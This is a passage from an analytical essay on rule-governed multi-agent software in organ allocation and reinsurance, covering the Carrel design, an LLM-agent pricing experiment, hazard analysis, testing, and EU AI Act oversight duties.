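1. The donor's hospital sends a finder agent with details of the donor and the kidney.
2. In the reception room, a manager checks the agent's electronic certificate, which proves that it comes from an authorised hospital, and whether the offer is complete.
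3. In the exchange room, another manager searches the waiting lists for a suitable patient and calls that patient's hospital.
4. The hospital's contact agent accepts or refuses the kidney. It may also ask to give the kidney to a different patient, but it has to state a reason, and the manager can reject the request.
5. If the two sides cannot agree, the manager calls another hospital.
6. In the confirmation room, the assignment remains provisional for a set time. The manager withdraws it if a request with higher priority arrives, and otherwise issues a delivery plan.

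The request in step 4 is a sensible way to include medical judgement. A doctor may know something about a patient that the waiting list doesn't show, and Carrel lets the doctor act on it within the institution and on its records.

Roles also limit access to patient data. An information agent can query the database for, say, the success rate of cornea transplants, but it receives only as much detail as its role permits. In each hospital, a separate database agent checks every request for clinical records. The institution manager's log meets a requirement of Spanish data protection law. Tolchinsky and colleagues also describe this manager as a guardian agent, which intervenes only when the system is about to enter an unsafe state, for example by breaking a Spanish rule on allocation.

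Their proposed extension to Carrel deals with organs that are discarded without being offered. When they wrote, Catalan hospitals were discarding 60% of the hearts and 85% of the lungs from the donors they detected. Coordinators would offer even the organs they considered unusable and give their arguments. A transplant unit could reply that the organ would suit one of its patients, and a new "evaluation room" would judge the arguments against medical criteria and past cases. The components for holding the criteria and cases had not yet been built, so this part of Carrel remained a specification.

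Another difficulty was translating the law into software. *From Human Regulations to Regulated Software Agents' Behaviour* (Vázquez-Salceda) gives the example of a rule that nobody may discriminate by age when choosing a recipient. A designer can write this as F(discriminate(x, y, age)), where F means "forbidden", but the formula blocks nothing because no agent has an action called "discriminate". Carrel's sample rules for kidneys match donors aged 12 to 59 with recipients in the same age range. Somebody with medical and legal authority has to decide whether such a rule is sound matching or unlawful discrimination before a programmer encodes it.

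### What is known of Carrel's use

Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues built a prototype of the tissue version in JADE, a toolkit for agent programs. The PROVENANCE Consortium's *Evaluation Report* (2006) describes the most realistic trial, which was of a related system for managing transplants. The system was meant to combine the records of several hospitals, laboratories and a transplant authority so that people could trace how a decision was made.

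In one scripted case, a hospital refused a liver because it had no reliable blood chemistry results. A second hospital accepted the liver, and the transplant failed. The combined record showed that the second hospital had relied on outdated results, and that a newer test showing high levels of two substances had arrived too late to be used. The system recorded enough to explain the failure but did nothing to prevent it. A guard could have held the acceptance until the test arrived or a doctor decided not to wait.

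The developers invited transplant coordinators and officials to try the system, but could not find a time that suited people who were on call day and night. They showed it instead to students on a transplant management course at the Hospital de Sant Pau in Barcelona, some of whom already worked in transplant units. The PROVENANCE Consortium's *Final Deployment* (2006) calls the result a demonstration system, in which some services represent hospitals and a transplant authority. Researchers specified Carrel, built a prototype and demonstrated a related system, but these publications don't report that either system allocated a real organ.

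### Organ allocation in service

Organ allocation in the United States resembles Carrel, although people make most of the decisions. *Social Learning in Lung Transplant Decision* (2024) describes the process for lungs. A national system ranks patients by blood type, waiting time, distance from the donor, and a score for urgency and expected survival. Regional non-profit organisations that recover organs then offer the lungs to patients in that order. A patient who provisionally refuses is no longer eligible for those lungs. If a hospital accepts lungs and then declines them at the last minute, the organisation may start an "expedited placement".

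The official policy also lets a regional organisation skip the queue and give an organ to a hospital it chooses if it finds that the organ might otherwise go to waste, as *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (2026) explains. The organisation may also make an "open offer" to several hospitals at once. Such bypasses used to account for about 1% of allocations, but the number has risen sharply.

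The same paper calls the threshold for a bypass opaque and subjective, and proposes using live data on the organ's condition to set it. As with overrides at drug cabinets, a count cannot show how many bypasses were justified, because some may have saved organs and others may have passed over patients who were next in line. Even without a new threshold, the regional organisations could record how many hours the organ had left and how many hospitals had refused it, so that reviewers could compare bypasses.

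### Reinsurance

A reinsurer might agree to pay an insurer's losses from a hurricane between $50 million and $150 million. If it accepts too many such contracts for the same coast, one storm could bankrupt it, so regulators require it to hold enough capital for very bad years. Dong (2025), in *Norm-Governed Multi-Agent Decision-Making in Simulator-Coupled Environments*, models the work of pricing these contracts as

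M = ⟨S, {Aᵢ}, T, {Ωᵢ}, O, C, R, N, U⟩

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| S | The possible states, including contracts, insured property, hazards and capital |
| Aᵢ | The actions open to agent i |
| T | The probability of each next state, which simulators of catastrophes, capital and the whole portfolio calculate |
| Ωᵢ, O | What agent i can observe, and how likely each observation is |
| C | Which agents may send messages to which others |
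| R | The rewards, such as return on capital |
| N | The institution's norms |
| U | Outside rules, such as the EU's capital requirements for insurers |

The simulators belong to the environment because they determine what follows from the agents' actions. N and U together define the feasible set F, which contains the allowed combinations of a state s and a joint action a. The model requires that

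Pr[(sₜ, aₜ) ∈ F for all t] = 1,

so the probability of ever leaving the feasible set is zero. This is regimentation written as a condition on probabilities.

Dong proves that replacing each infeasible joint action with the closest feasible one makes any group of agents comply. The proof assumes that a feasible action always exists. After a severe hurricane, however, a reinsurer may be short of capital whatever it does next, and would need a rule for returning to compliance. The closest feasible action may also barely satisfy the limit, which leaves little room for errors in the simulators.

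In the experiment, language-model agents read contracts, ran the simulators, proposed prices and objected to one another's proposals. If the capital agent found that a price would leave too little capital, it sent a "constraint" message and the pricing agent revised the proposal. Governance agents looked for contradictions and decided when to involve a human.

Real contracts are confidential, so Dong generated 500 synthetic ones, each with a correct reading so that mistakes could be measured. The simulated hazards were wind, flood and wildfire. The table compares the full team with two baselines and with the same team without its governance agents. The three systems that use a language model all used the same model.

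| System | Variance of prices (fixed rules = 1) | Return on required capital | Errors in reading contracts | Contracts sent to a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 1.00 | 0.74 | 19% | 42% |
| One language-model agent | 0.82 | 0.79 | 14% | 31% |
| Full team | 0.63 | 0.83 | 10% | 18% |
| Team without governance agents | 0.72 | 0.81 | 16% | 27% |

The full team did best on every measure, and the ranking did not change when Dong varied the capital limits by 10% or changed the correlation between hazards. Without the governance agents, the team misread contracts slightly more often than a single agent did, so dividing the work did not by itself improve accuracy. Sending a lower share of contracts to humans is good only if the system still sends the dangerous ones, and the table cannot show whether it does.

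The experiment is weak evidence for building norms into the environment, because it relied on agents to enforce them. The formal model makes infeasible actions impossible, but in the experiment the capital, portfolio and governance agents enforced the limits "as part of their policies", which Dong specified in prompts. Without the governance agents, the team occasionally broke the limits on capital or concentration, but Dong doesn't report how often any of the systems did so. Dong could have tested the model's main idea by comparing these systems with a version in which a guard checked each quote against the capital limit and refused those that exceeded it.

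Such a guard would still depend on the agents reading the contract correctly. If they misread a storm surge exclusion as excluding all flood, the capital simulator would underestimate the possible losses and the guard would approve the quote. With reading errors at 10%, a reinsurer would want a person to confirm the main terms before signing. Dong likewise leaves final authority to human experts. The design has been tested only in simulation, without real contracts or working underwriters.

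### How the work changes the design

The right design depends on how long people have to decide, what they can undo, what the software can observe, and who has authority and liability. The table compares the two fields with the opioid cabinet.

| | Organ allocation | Reinsurance | Opioid cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people undo a mistake? | Until the operation | Easily before signing, and at a cost afterwards | For a short time, with naloxone |
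| Time to decide | Hours | Usually days or weeks | Minutes |
| What the software cannot observe | The organ's true condition | Future losses | The patient's response to the drug |
| Who may be liable | The hospitals and the transplant organisation | The reinsurer | The hospital and its vendors |
| Who has the final say | Surgeons and coordinators | Underwriters and risk committees | Pharmacists, and nurses in an emergency |

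A designer should put the strictest guard just before the irreversible step. In reinsurance that step is signing the contract, so agents can safely propose hundreds of bad prices as long as none is signed. Carrel's provisional assignments are similar, because the manager can still withdraw a kidney before it issues the delivery plan. The opioid cabinet leaves no time to withdraw a drug between release and use, so its guard has to control the drawer itself.

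How long a decision can wait determines what the system should do when nobody answers. A reinsurer can leave a quote pending until an underwriter returns from holiday. An organ offer needs a deadline for each reply and another hospital to call next, because the organ can become unusable during a delay. On a hospital ward, the system should alert someone who can reach the patient when a deadline is missed.

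Somebody has to inspect what the software cannot observe. A surgical team examines an organ during or after its removal and may still reject it, so an institution should treat acceptance as conditional until that examination is done. A reinsurer, however, cannot inspect a future hurricane and has to rely on simulators. It could compare several of them, a task Dong gives to a "model risk" agent.

Liability affects what the record must contain. If one reinsurer signs the contract, its log mainly has to show which of its own staff and agents approved the terms. A transplant involves a transplant organisation, several laboratories and at least one hospital, often two. Each may blame another, so the records must connect a test result at one organisation with a decision at the next, as in the case of the failed liver.

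Human authority is useful only where people have information or judgement that the software lacks. Surgeons can see the organ, so it makes sense to let them reject it. Checking a legal capital limit only requires comparing two numbers, and an underwriter has no similar advantage over a program at that, so an underwriter should not be able to waive the limit alone.

### When the institution itself fails

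A system can be dangerous even when the rules it applies are correct. In a hazard analysis, safety engineers therefore start with a harm, such as a usable heart going to waste, and work backwards to everything that could cause it, including cases where every component works as specified. A hazard analysis of Carrel's published design reveals several problems.

| Event | Why it is dangerous | Possible remedy |
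|---|---|---|
| A hospital's agent never answers an offer | The protocol for exchanging organs sets no time limit for a reply | Call the next hospital after a fixed time |
| A tissue request of the highest urgency finds no match | One norm blocks all other confirmations until that request receives a tissue | Block only confirmations of the same tissue, and end the block when the search fails |
| A hospital's certificate expires during the night | The reception room turns its agent away | Let a coordinator on duty admit the hospital |
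| Carrel goes offline | Hospitals have agreed to make all offers through Carrel | Allow offers by telephone during an outage |

The second problem comes from a norm meant to put urgent patients first. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues forbade confirming tissue for any other patient while an urgent request was waiting. Under this wording, an urgent request for a cornea would also block a bone for another patient. If no bank had a suitable cornea, the requesting agent would leave and the block would never end.

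Each institution also needs a safe fallback for when it stops working. A reinsurer can sign no new contracts until its software is running again. The opioid drawer can stay shut if a senior nurse has a key. Organ allocation cannot safely pause, so its staff need a second method, such as the telephone calls that Carrel was meant to replace. They would have to practise it regularly, because a procedure that nobody has used for years is unlikely to work when it is suddenly needed. They would also need to know exactly when authority passes from the software to the telephone and back, or the two methods might result in the same heart being allocated to different patients.

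An error in the simulator's loss estimates would be harder to notice than an outage. In Dong's synthetic portfolios, the loss expected once in 200 years averaged 78% of capital, or $780 million for a reinsurer with $1 billion in capital. If the true figure were 30% higher, the loss would be $1.014 billion and exceed the reinsurer's capital, even though every contract had passed the check. All the agents would rely on the same estimate, so none would have reason to object. Comparing the simulator's past forecasts with actual losses could expose the error, but evidence about very rare events accumulates slowly.

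### Testing the whole system

Testing can start with the rules alone. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues published 13 sample rules for matching kidneys, and a few invented patients are enough to find faults in them:

- Kidneys from donors between 1 and 4 years old go to recipients under 4, and those from donors aged 4 to 11 go to recipients over 4. A child recorded as exactly 4 can therefore receive no kidney from any donor under 60, and an older donor would almost certainly be too heavy to match.
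- Suppose a donor is 65, and the kidneys filter well but have 20% scarring. One rule says to transplant a single kidney and another says to transplant both.
- If a donor is 75 and the kidneys have little scarring, no rule specifies the recipient's age or how many kidneys to use. If the same kidneys had more scarring, a rule would apply.

These errors were in a paper's examples, and doctors would probably have noticed them. But a program would apply them to every patient, and the four-year-old's family might never learn why no organ was offered.

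The next stage is to simulate many patients over time, because a rule that is reasonable for one kidney may have bad effects on the waiting list. *The ETKidney simulator* (2025) reports that organ exchange organisations already do this. The United States used a simulator to revise its kidney rules in 2014, as did France in 2015 and the United Kingdom in 2019. The new simulator lets Eurotransplant, which allocates organs across several European countries, estimate the effects of a rule before adopting it.

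A simulation will make wrong predictions if real people respond to the rules in ways it does not include. A model in which regional organisations bypassed the queue in 1% of cases would not have predicted the recent rise in bypassing. Tests should therefore also involve the people who will use the system. At first, the system should run alongside the existing procedure, without control over real organs or drugs. Testers should create faults on purpose, for example by disconnecting the record, delaying a laboratory result or leaving an offer unanswered. The developers of the transplant demonstration could not get busy coordinators to attend even one session, so hospitals would have to set aside paid time for such tests.

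### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act legally requires some of these precautions for high-risk AI systems. Under Article 12, such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it works. The system's provider and the organisation that uses it must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months.

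Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system in a safe state. They must also remain aware that people tend to trust automated advice too much. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

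These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The earlier date is for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and the later one is for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as many medical devices.

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that help public authorities decide who is eligible for health care, which might cover an agent that selects organ recipients. It also includes systems that price life and health insurance for individuals, but not those that price property reinsurance. On the ward, the pharmacist agent might count as a medical device. The lock might not count as AI, because the Act's recitals exclude software that only executes rules written by people. The hospital should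 log the lock's decisions even if the lock doesn't count as AI.

The hardest duty for an organ allocation system to meet would be allowing a stop in a safe state. Halting the software while a heart is waiting is safe only if a coordinator can take over the search at once. To do that, the coordinator needs an up-to-date copy of the waiting list and a record of which hospitals have already refused the heart.
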